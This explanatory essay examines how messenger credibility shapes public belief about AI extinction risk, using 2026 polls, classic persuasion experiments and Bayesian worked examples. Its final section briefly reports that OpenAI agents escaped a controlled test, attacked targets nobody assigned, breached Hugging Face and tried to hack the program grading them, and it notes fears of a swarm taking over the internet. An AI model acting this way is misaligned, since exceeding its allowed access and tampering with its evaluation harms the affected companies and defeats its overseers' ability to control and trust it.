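# Messenger credibility and in-group effects on public beliefs about AI risk

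## What the public believes about AI risk and how a messenger's effect is measured

Messenger credibility is an audience's judgement of whether the person or organisation behind a message knows the subject and would speak honestly about it. An in-group effect is the extra weight people give to a messenger who shares their party, faith, profession or culture. Both ideas come from research on politics, health and climate, and now also apply to AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes very large harm, up to human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

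When an AI executive, a scientist or a senator says that AI could kill everyone, does the audience's belief change? And would it have changed as much if somebody else had said the same thing?

Many people have warned about the risks of AI. In September 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, were calling for slower development, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The same month, an Anthropic researcher publicly quit over the danger, and another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. All four are insiders, meaning current or former executives or employees of a company that develops advanced AI. University scientists,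 authors and clergy have also given warnings, as have politicians who agree on little else. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a Washington forum headlined by both Senator Bernie Sanders, a progressive, and Steve Bannon, a far-right former Trump adviser.

Individual researchers had warned for years, and in March 2023 a large group of experts, including Yoshua Bengio, signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The best-known joint warning about extinction followed on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Bengio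 and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed, as did professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, but no leader of Meta did. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might open up discussion. Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, reported another reason from Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, who said the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

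It is unclear whether the statement changed public opinion. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that BusinessWorld carried earlier that month, 61% of Americans already believed AI could threaten civilization. The Center's press release apparently cited the same figure, but as the share who believe AI "threatens humanity's future". It omitted "could", and such a change in wording can shift poll results by many points. Because both company heads and independent academics signed the statement, even a clear rise in concern would not have shown which group's signatures caused it. If anything, concern fell over the next two years. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

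### How wording drives the headline figure

Between 13 and 15 September 2026, the London firm Public First, working for Politico, asked 2,064 American adults how large the risk is that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity. According to the Express Tribune, 17% chose "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate", so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

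Other pollsters got much smaller numbers. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In October, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults found that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

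So is it a quarter of Americans or three quarters? Put the answers in order of size and the puzzle mostly goes away.

| What respondents said | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September |
| At least a "moderate" risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune |
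| "Significant" risk or "almost certain" | 37% | the same poll |
| "High risk" of human extinction | 33% | ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | The Argument, in Jain |
| "Almost certain" that AI destroys humanity | 17% | Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune |

Roughly speaking, each answer commits the respondent to more than the one above it. For example, a woman who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten is concerned and may well call the risk moderate, but she will say that extinction is not likely. She would then be counted among the 73% and the 63% but not the 27%, without contradicting herself.

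This order is slightly neater than the data support. The polls reached different people on different dates, and The Argument finished its interviews three months before the September warnings, so some of the gap between 27% and the later figures may reflect a real change in opinion. The size of that change is unknown because no poll asked the same question at the start and end of this period. The 46-point difference between June's 27% and late September's 73% is therefore not a measure of how much that month's messengers persuaded people.

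The verb and the answer options also matter. Early in 2026 YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that "a technology" *will* cause the end of the human race, and 41% were. That is 32 points below Quinnipiac's figure, even though anyone who fears extinction from AI should logically also fear extinction from a technology. Quinnipiac's question named AI and asked what it *could potentially* threaten. In YouGov's poll, 14% took neither side, compared with 2% in Quinnipiac's. A middle option has a similar effect. Quinnipiac found that 53% expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Gallup, which asked about society and let people answer that harm and good are equal, found 39%, with 52% choosing the middle option.

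Questions that ask people to choose from a list measure how they rank AI against other dangers. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Someone who thinks AI could well end humanity won't be counted as choosing AI if they put three other dangers first.

What respondents read before they answer can also affect their answers. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, opened its questions on superhuman AI with a long description. It said that many AI researchers expect a rapid jump from expert-level to superhuman systems, possibly within weeks, and that critics warn of extreme risks. Afterwards, 66% rated potential extinction a good reason not to build such systems.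 The description is itself a small warning backed by scientists' authority, and because every respondent received it, the survey can't show how much it affected their answers.

Some changes to a survey make little difference, though. In 2023, critics of a YouGov poll objected to the questions that came before the one on AI and human extinction. YouGov moved the question about pausing AI research later, dropped the one about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, first asked about human extinction from any cause, and got about the same result. On this evidence, what a question asks seems to affect the answers more than the questions around it do.

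### Belief, worry, policy support and salience

These polls also mix outcomes that a warning could change separately. Belief is what a person takes to be true, ideally expressed as a probability, and The Argument's 27% comes closest to measuring it. Worry is a feeling, which Quinnipiac's 73% measures. Policy support is what people want companies or governments to do. Salience is how important an issue is to a person compared with others. AI's salience is low, since only 6% of voters polled by The Argument put it among their top two issues.

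Worry about AI and support for restricting it do not always go together. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, yet want development slowed rather than stopped. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer 2026, while the share who expect AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, which is not a statistically significant change. Opposition may have grown without more pessimism about AI because data centers also raise concerns about noise and electricity bills.

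Measured support for policy also varies with the wording of the question. Public First asked Americans to choose between pausing AI, on the ground that it is already "good enough", and developing it further for its benefits; 48% chose the pause and 31% chose development. When Quinnipiac offered four options on pace, 30% wanted development of powerful AI to stop until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted it to slow down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reported, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. These results don't show that supporters fear extinction. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% named humans using AI to do harm and 33% named autonomous AI agents. Someone more worried about human misuse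 could support all of these measures and still think it far-fetched that AI would kill everyone.

A study that finds more support for a pause in AI development after a senator's speech has measured support for a policy, which may or may not reflect a belief that AI is dangerous.

### What each method can show

A single poll measures opinions on a given day and can show which opinions go together. Most mistakes in interpreting polls involve those links between opinions. Polls also have a margin of sampling error, and Fox News notes in its methodology that question wording and order can influence results too.

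A poll finding that people who trust scientists worry more about AI would not show that scientists persuaded them. The same pattern could appear in a hypothetical town of 1,000 people where no scientist has ever spoken about AI. Half the town follows technology news closely. Those 500 people read about accidents and hacks, and 80% of them worry about AI as a result. They also read about new medicines, which leads 80% of them to trust scientists. Of the other 500, 30% worry and 40% trust scientists. Within each half, people who trust scientists are no more likely to worry than people who don't. Across the whole town, however, 63% of those who trust scientists worry about AI, compared with about 43% of those who don't, because people who follow technology news are more likely to do both.

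Across both halves, the town has 600 people who trust scientists (400 and 200), of whom 380, or 63%, worry. Among the 400 who do not trust scientists, 170 worry, or about 43%. The gap is about 20 points, even though no one in the town has been persuaded. In real life, causation could also run the other way, with people who already worry coming to trust the scientists who agree with them.

In the Bryson Gillette survey, 79% of the respondents who knew most about what AI can already do called potential extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least. Knowledge may increase concern, but part of the gap may exist because the least knowledgeable respondents have weaker opinions about everything to do with AI. They were also less enthusiastic about the benefits of expert-level AI, with 68% calling curing diseases a good reason to build it, compared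 with 91% of the most knowledgeable.

Pollsters sometimes ask people directly whether a warning influenced them. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost one in four Britons said stark warnings had led them to use AI less or give it up. These answers show only what people think changed their behaviour. Some of them might have lost interest anyway and used the headlines to justify it.

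A before-and-after survey is better because it at least measures the change. Such data are scarce, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys of opinion on AI capture only one moment. The best method is to survey the same people again. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 Americans twice, and comparing each person's two answers shrank the range of uncertainty by about a quarter. Surveying a new sample each time is less precise. Reuters/Ipsos found that 36% of respondents in August and 39% on 20 September thought AI was having a negative impact on society, but with about 1,300 people in each sample, chance alone can produce a difference of nearly four points.

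Even a solid rise in concern would leave the cause unclear. By September the public had heard from executives, a researcher who resigned, senators and Bannon. It had also learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems. If concern rose, the hack is as plausible a cause as any speaker.

Focus groups and long interviews bring out people's reasons in their own words. The closest example on AI is a set of open-ended interviews that YouGov ran with an AI interviewer, in which 32% of respondents talked about corporate responsibility, including developers' profit motives. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* quotes a Minnesota truck driver who named his own job as his first concern and then mentioned the film *Terminator* ("People relate to that"). Remarks like these suggest what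 an experiment should test, but researchers cannot learn from them how many people share a view or who persuaded them.

For the question of who persuades, only a survey experiment will really do. The researcher splits, say, 4,000 people at random into four groups of 1,000. One group reads nothing. The other three read an identical warning under the name of an AI executive, a university scientist or a senator, and then everyone answers the same questions. Write B for a group's average belief:

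- effect of the executive's warning = B(executive) − B(nothing)
- messenger effect = B(executive) − B(scientist)

Because people were assigned at random to what they read, followers of technology news are spread about evenly across the groups, which removes the problem in the invented town example. Measuring an in-group effect takes one more step. The researcher calculates how much more Republicans' beliefs shift in response to a Republican senator than to a Democratic one, makes the same calculation for Democrats, and subtracts the second result from the first.

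Measuring a messenger's effect requires a large sample. With 1,000 people in each group and opinion near an even split, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 4.4 points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true messenger effect of 3 points, a researcher needs roughly 4,400 people per group. An in-group effect is the difference between two such differences, each measured in half the sample, so estimating it with the same precision takes about four times as many people. A small experiment that detects no messenger effect has therefore often ruled out only a large effect.

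Experiments are also artificial. People read the warning because the survey shows it to them, nobody argues against it, and they answer within minutes. By late 2026, many people in the control group have also already heard such warnings outside the experiment. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. An experiment on such people measures the effect of one more warning, which could be much smaller than the effect of the first.

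### Outside the United States

Most of this evidence is American. The broadest exception is Public First's September poll of more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain). In each country, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). An average of 12% called it almost certain, compared with 17% in the United States. The French figure for at least a moderate risk was 62.3%, and only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less alarmed, according to Loupia's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* (2026). Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

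The wording gap also appears in Britain. Close to two thirds of Britons in that poll saw at least a moderate risk, but when YouGov asked 1,287 British adults in December 2025 whether they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, 75% said they were. The difference is similar to the one between the Public First and Quinnipiac results in the United States.

All six countries are rich Western democracies, and their polls measure opinion without comparing messengers. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports a British survey that did name a messenger. Nearly six in ten respondents agreed with Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. But no second group judged the same forecast under another name or no name, so we can't tell from this figure whether Amodei's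 name raised or lowered agreement. The forecast also concerns job losses, a narrower harm than extinction.

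## How listeners judge the source of a warning

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students in a Yale history course identical articles attributed to different sources. The British poll on Amodei's forecast did not include this comparison. None of the classic experiments on source credibility concerned AI, so applying their findings to AI warnings is an inference.

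Five days before the main session, the students filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, which also asked how trustworthy they found a long list of people and publications. At the session, one of the experimenters, appearing as a guest lecturer, handed out booklets of four short articles on antihistamine drugs, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each article ended with the name of its source. Some students read the article on the feasibility of an atomic submarine with J. Robert Oppenheimer named as its source. Oppenheimer was the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory, and 94% of the class considered him trustworthy. Others read the same article with the source given as *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, which 1% considered trustworthy.

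Immediately after reading, a net 23.0% of cases had moved towards the article's position when the source was trustworthy, compared with 6.6% when it wasn't. (Net means those who moved towards the position minus those who moved away.) Each figure covers 122 readings, so the net changes were 28 and 8. On submarines, the net change was 36% with the trustworthy source and zero with the untrustworthy one. On cinemas, a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than the trustworthy source, *Fortune* magazine.

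The students learned about as much from the sources they distrusted as from those they trusted, averaging 3.3 and 3.4 correct answers respectively on a four-question quiz about each article. They knew what *Pravda* had written but didn't accept it. Four weeks later, though, the difference in opinion had disappeared. The net change since before the reading was about 12% for the trustworthy sources and 14% for the untrustworthy ones.

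The sleeper effect is a delayed rise in the influence of a message from a distrusted source. Hovland and Weiss suggested that a month after reading arguments about submarines attributed to *Pravda*, a reader remembers the arguments but doesn't spontaneously connect them to the newspaper. This explanation doesn't require readers to forget the source entirely, and most of the students could still recall it when asked.

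Only 61 students attended all three sessions of this study, and it had no control group that read nothing, so nobody could tell whether Oppenheimer's name had made the message more persuasive or *Pravda*'s had made it less so. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 data sets, some of which included such control groups. Messages from a credible source were no more persuasive than the same messages with no source named. Readers apparently assume that an unnamed author is credible, in which case naming a distrusted source weakens a message more than naming a trusted one strengthens it. People who had just read a message from a distrusted source still stood 0.19 standard deviations closer to its position than people who had read nothing, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 58th percentile.

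The pooled data support the sleeper effect much less than the Yale result did. Over an average of two and a half weeks, agreement with credible messages fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Agreement with discredited messages rose by 0.08, but it rose by the same amount among people who had read no message. So the gap closes mainly because the credible messenger's advantage wears off. A real rise, of about 0.25, appeared only when readers were able and motivated to think about the message and learned the reason for doubting it after reading it. When that reason was a non-credible source rather than a note declaring the message false, the average rise was only 0.02.

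Most of these data sets came from American students, with typically 27 people in the group that received the discredited message. Still, they give little reason to expect that a warning from a distrusted AI executive will become more persuasive over time. They also suggest that survey experiments that collect answers within minutes will overstate how much the messenger's identity matters a month later.

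### Two reasons to doubt a speaker

Credibility combines expertise and trustworthiness, and the Yale comparison can't separate the two. A student in 1951 might have thought that *Pravda* knew nothing about American submarines, or that it knew and would lie.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) distinguished two reasons listeners doubt a speaker. A listener suspects *knowledge bias* when the speaker's background seems to have shown them only part of the truth. For example, a safety researcher who spends every working day making AI systems misbehave may be sincere and still overestimate the danger, because she mostly sees failures. A listener suspects *reporting bias* when the speaker seems to know the truth but has a reason not to tell it, as with an executive who wants investors to think his product is immensely powerful.

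In their account, a listener who knows what pressures a speaker is under first predicts what those pressures would lead the speaker to say. If the speaker says that, the listener can't tell whether the facts or the pressures produced the message. If the speaker says the opposite, the pressures can't explain it, so the facts become the most plausible explanation. Readers in their research judged such a speaker less biased and changed their own opinions more.

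The best-known demonstration is a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, described in Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*. A criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, but persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts. He was persuasive in the first case because he had nothing to gain from the argument, not because listeners had come to think of him as honest in general.

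However, arguing against one's own interest removes only the suspicion of reporting bias. The criminal may still know very little about what reduces crime. It is also hard to tell whether a warning goes against an AI company's interest. It could frighten customers and bring on regulation, but it could also advertise how powerful the product is or encourage rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. Listeners who disagree about what benefits the company will disagree about whether it has spoken against its own interest.

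### When people weigh the arguments

Listeners often judge a warning without thinking about the speaker's motives. Two related dual-process theories, the elaboration-likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model, describe when people take such shortcuts. Both start from the idea that thinking through an argument takes effort. People who have the ability and a reason to make that effort respond to the quality of the arguments. People who lack the ability or the reason tend to rely on a simple cue, such as the speaker's title, and a rule of thumb like "experts are usually right".

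Chaiken (1980) varied how much the topic mattered to readers. Readers with a stake in it responded to the number of arguments in the message, and the communicator's likability made little difference. Readers without a stake relied on simple rules about the source. Opinion change that came from the content also lasted longer.

A reader can think in both ways at once, finding an argument convincing but holding back because of who made it. Kumkale and Albarracín took their results as evidence that an argument and its source can influence people at the same time. The sleeper effect depends on both influences, because the arguments have to make an impression before doubt about the source can suppress it.

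AI's low salience suggests that most people have little motivation to study warnings about it. If so, the messenger's identity should strongly influence their beliefs, but only briefly. However, people can have a personal stake in an issue they rarely think about. A warning that AI could kill everyone is personally relevant to any listener who thinks it might be true. Someone who finds it far-fetched has no reason to work through the arguments, and may never reach the ones that could change their mind.

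### A warning as evidence

Dual-process researchers mostly treat the source and the arguments as alternative routes to persuasion. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, instead ask how much a sensible listener should move after taking both into account. Their answer uses Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to apply with odds. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, since there is one chance for the danger and nine against. Then:

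- posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio
- likelihood ratio = P(warning if the danger is real) ÷ P(warning if it is not)

The prior is what the listener believed before the warning, and the posterior is what they should believe after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the messenger would give the warning if the danger were real, divided by the probability that they would give it if there were nothing to worry about. People tend to overlook the second probability.

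Suppose a listener starts with a 10% belief that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. The probabilities below are invented.

| Messenger, as the listener sees them | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested scientist | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |
| Company that also gains from warning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 13% |
| Employee who resigns in protest | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 53% |
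| Company that would warn either way | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 10% |

The 31% is the share of the scientist's warnings that are correct. In 1,000 situations just like the listener's, the danger would be real in 100, and the scientist would warn in 80 of those. In the other 900 there would be no danger, but the scientist would still warn in 180. That makes 260 warnings, of which 80, or 31%, are correct.

When the danger is real, the company warns as often as the scientist. But it also warns in 540 of the 900 safe situations, far more often than the scientist does, so only 80 of its 620 warnings are correct. Its warning therefore raises the listener's estimate of the danger only to 13%, a shift so small that it would probably not change their answer to any of the polls on extinction. A listener who thinks the company would warn regardless of the facts is entirely reasonable to leave their estimate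 unchanged.

A warning can even lower a listener's belief in the danger. Suppose a listener thinks a company with a dangerous system might keep quiet to avoid regulators, while a company with a disappointing one might exaggerate how powerful and dangerous it is. If the listener puts the probability of a warning at 0.6 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, the likelihood ratio is 0.75, and a 10% belief that the system is dangerous falls to just under 8%. Hahn and colleagues give the simpler case of a known liar, whose statement makes the opposite more likely.

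### What a costly signal adds

A resignation is the strongest evidence in the table, although it is the least likely event. Most employees who see a real danger will stay in their jobs because they have mortgages or shares, or think they can do more good inside. The chance that one of them resigns in protest is therefore only 0.3. The chance is 0.03 for an employee who doesn't believe in the danger, who has even less reason to give up the salary.

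A costly signal is an act that someone insincere would be less willing to perform. The sacrifice involved in speaking out makes a warning more convincing only when it deters the insincere more than the sincere. If it cut both of the company's probabilities to a tenth, to 0.08 and 0.06, their ratio would still be 1.33, and the warning would be no more convincing.

An employee who already has a better-paid job at a rival, or a book contract, gives up less by resigning. A listener who knows this might put the false-alarm probability at 0.15 instead of 0.03, and belief would then rise to 18% instead of 53%. Sacrifice also doesn't show that the employee is well informed. People have given up careers for causes that turned out to be mistaken, and an employee who resigns may have seen only one alarming part of the company. In terms of the 1978 distinction, resigning counters the suspicion of reporting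 bias but not of knowledge bias.

Silence is also informative, but more so from some messengers than others. If the scientist in the table says nothing, belief should fall from 10% to under 3%, because this scientist would probably have spoken up about a real danger. If nobody resigns, belief should fall only to about 7%. Most people don't resign even when they are worried, so the public gets little reassurance when an AI company's staff stay.

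### How far a doubtful source can move anyone

The scientist's 0.8 and 0.2 could come from a more basic judgement about reliability. Say the listener thinks there is a 60% chance that the scientist is reliable, meaning that the scientist warns exactly when the danger is real. The remaining 40% is the chance that the scientist's warnings are no better than a coin toss. Then:

- P(warning if the danger is real) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8
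- P(warning if it is not) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

These figures already assume that a reliable scientist never makes a mistake, so stronger evidence would not move this listener past 31%. Hahn and colleagues derive the general result that a partly reliable source can change belief only so far, however strong the evidence it reports. A company that publishes a longer and more technical warning may not persuade people who doubt its honesty, because the added evidence does not address that doubt.

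A message can overcome the limit set by its messenger's credibility if it improves the listener's opinion of the messenger. Hahn and colleagues point out that a new acquaintance who argues thoroughly and in a well-organized way comes to seem more of an expert.

But the content of a message can also damage trust. The scientist is reliable in only 60 of the 260 situations in which they warn, so hearing the warning should lower the listener's trust in the scientist from 60% to 23%. A second listener who starts with the same trust but is already 90% sure of the danger should raise that trust to 73%, because the warning is what they would expect a reliable scientist to say. Both listeners become more convinced of the danger, and neither makes a mistake in drawing opposite conclusions about the scientist.

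### Why ten warnings may count as one

If two scientists reach their views separately, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two warnings, each with a ratio of 4, give a combined ratio of 16 and raise the listener's belief from 10% to 64%. A third such warning raises it to 88%. By this arithmetic, a few dozen experts should convince almost anyone.

Belief should reach 64% only if the two scientists judge the danger separately. If the second scientist only repeats what the first one said, the listener should stay at 31%. Suppose instead that the second follows the first scientist half the time and otherwise judges independently. Once the first has warned, the second will warn with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't. The second warning then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises belief to 40%.

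A shared motive has the same effect as copying. If ten companies had unrelated reasons for warning, and each warning had a likelihood ratio of 1.33, together they would raise a listener's belief in the danger to 66%. But if all ten warn because warnings impress investors, they will tend to warn together whether or not the danger is real. The other nine warnings then add little to the first, and the listener's belief stays at about 13%.

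The joint statement of May 2023 lies between these extremes. Many signatories worked outside the AI companies, so a single commercial motive can't explain all the signatures. But the professors from other fields may well have relied on the judgement of the AI scientists, and everyone signed the same sentence. Sanders and Bannon are a similar case. No party interest explains why both would warn about AI, so their agreement is more informative than agreement between two senators from one party. It would be less informative if both had got their concerns from the same few researchers.

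### Do people reason like this?

Hahn and colleagues tested the account in two experiments. In one, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues in which, for example, Dave tells Jimmy that a new drug is safe. Dave has read that either one experiment or fifty found no side effects, and he read it either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address that looked like spam. The students then rated how convinced Jimmy should be. Both the source and the number of experiments affected the ratings, and fifty experiments reported in *Science* scored higher than the two advantages added together would imply, as one would expect if people multiply the two factors, at least roughly.

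The other experiment asked 120 Cardiff undergraduates about their own beliefs before and after they read a recommendation for an energy drink. The source clearly mattered only for a middling argument, which consisted of praise from athletes. It made no reliable difference to a strong argument with test results or a very weak one about the drink's bubbles. This fits the theory, but other patterns would too, because the theory allows the source to matter either more or less as the argument improves, depending on where on the scale beliefs start and finish. Only 20 students read each version, and the rating scale was too coarse to work out anyone's likelihood ratio. The experiments are decent evidence that people combine source and content, but they don't show that people would go from 10% to 31% when a scientist warns them.

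Older experiments suggest that people would change their beliefs less than Bayes' theorem requires. If a bag holds either 80% red chips and 20% blue ones, or the reverse, drawing a red chip has a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as the scientist's warning. It should raise someone's confidence that the bag is mostly red from 50% to 80%. In many studies of this type, from the 1960s on, people's confidence rose by less than it should have. Hahn and colleagues defend the participants, arguing that they may not have fully trusted the experimenter and were right not to, since experimenters had typically fixed the "random" draws in advance. That could be true, but if theorists can assume whatever level of distrust fits the data, they can make almost any failure to update enough look rational.

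Other departures from the theorem are harder to justify. If uninvolved readers respond to how likable a speaker is, they are responding to something that has almost no bearing on whether the danger is real. The fading of the credible source's advantage is also a problem. A listener who followed the theorem would take the source into account once, on hearing the message, and keep the resulting belief even after forgetting the source in the following weeks.

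People may also misjudge the probabilities that go into the calculation. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe how people see more bias in others than in themselves, particularly in others who disagree with them. Someone who does this will overestimate how often opponents raise false alarms, and so will wrongly conclude that their warnings are almost worthless, even if the arithmetic is correct.

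The Yale data contain a hint of this. When an article came from a trustworthy source, students who already shared its view called the conclusion justified in 72% of cases, compared with 50% for students who disagreed or had no opinion. Some of that gap may come from a motivated refusal to hear unwelcome news. But a listener who starts out doubting a claim also has good reason to think less of whoever makes it, as the scientist's fall from 60% to 23% illustrates. If a survey finds that people who doubt AI risk also distrust the scientists who warn about it, bias and sound reasoning would explain the result equally well.

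## Warnings from AI companies and their employees

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent about three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), though Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) dates the post to Monday, 7 September. Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" by the end of the decade.

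Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic soon agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), put the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that concern was greater among more senior employees.

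Dario Amodei followed on Saturday 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since roughly the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every leading company, with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian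 ones.

Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote "Dario is right." Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports.

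These people did not all warn of the same thing. Coxon and Hubinger warned of extinction. The harm Amodei put a date on was a hijacked internet and perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Altman and Musk endorsed a slower pace but gave no probability in those replies. Anyone who remembers the week as "AI bosses say there's a 10% chance we all die" is attributing a researcher's personal estimate to the bosses.

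### Candour, salesmanship or both

Coxon expected people to suspect a marketing stunt and denied it in his post. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, that is good evidence that the fear is sincere, because a company that used fear as advertising would express more of it in public than in private. Outsiders cannot verify the private conversations, although Hubinger and Marks confirmed that their colleagues hold the belief.

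The case for treating these warnings as testimony against interest rests on what the speakers admitted. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion when its head of alignment science announced that it had no plan for controlling the technology it was racing to build. Amodei had made a similar admission in January. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, and called it "somewhat awkward" for an AI chief executive to say so. The belief also predates the share sale. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2022, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified losing control of AI, so Hubinger's figure would not have stood out among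 their answers.

Some people see the same admissions as advertising. They reason that a product that might take over the world must be extraordinarily powerful, and that investors pay for power. Jensen Huang, who then ran the chipmaker Nvidia, said in early September that AI labs stressed security dangers because they planned to sell cybersecurity products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* describes a related suspicion, that executives talk up the danger to present themselves as the best people to manage it. Quartz had made a similar complaint about Amodei's January essay, which it said he delivered from "a podium built out of venture capital".

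Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model earlier in 2026 can be read both as a costly warning and as marketing. The company limited the release because it judged that the model posed unique cybersecurity threats. That presumably cost it sales, but it was also excellent advertising for the model. The warnings did not keep investors away, since Anthropic's share offering in November raised $81 billion, the most of any company in history.

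The warnings have been poor advertising to the general public. In May 2026, Futurism described executives who could not understand why Americans disliked AI, and argued that industry leaders' own talk of extinction was part of the reason. Frightening the public might still be profitable if it impressed investors enough. But Marks's statement that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour, is harder to explain as advertising. Huang was also not a neutral judge, because Nvidia sells chips to the AI labs and would lose money in a slowdown.

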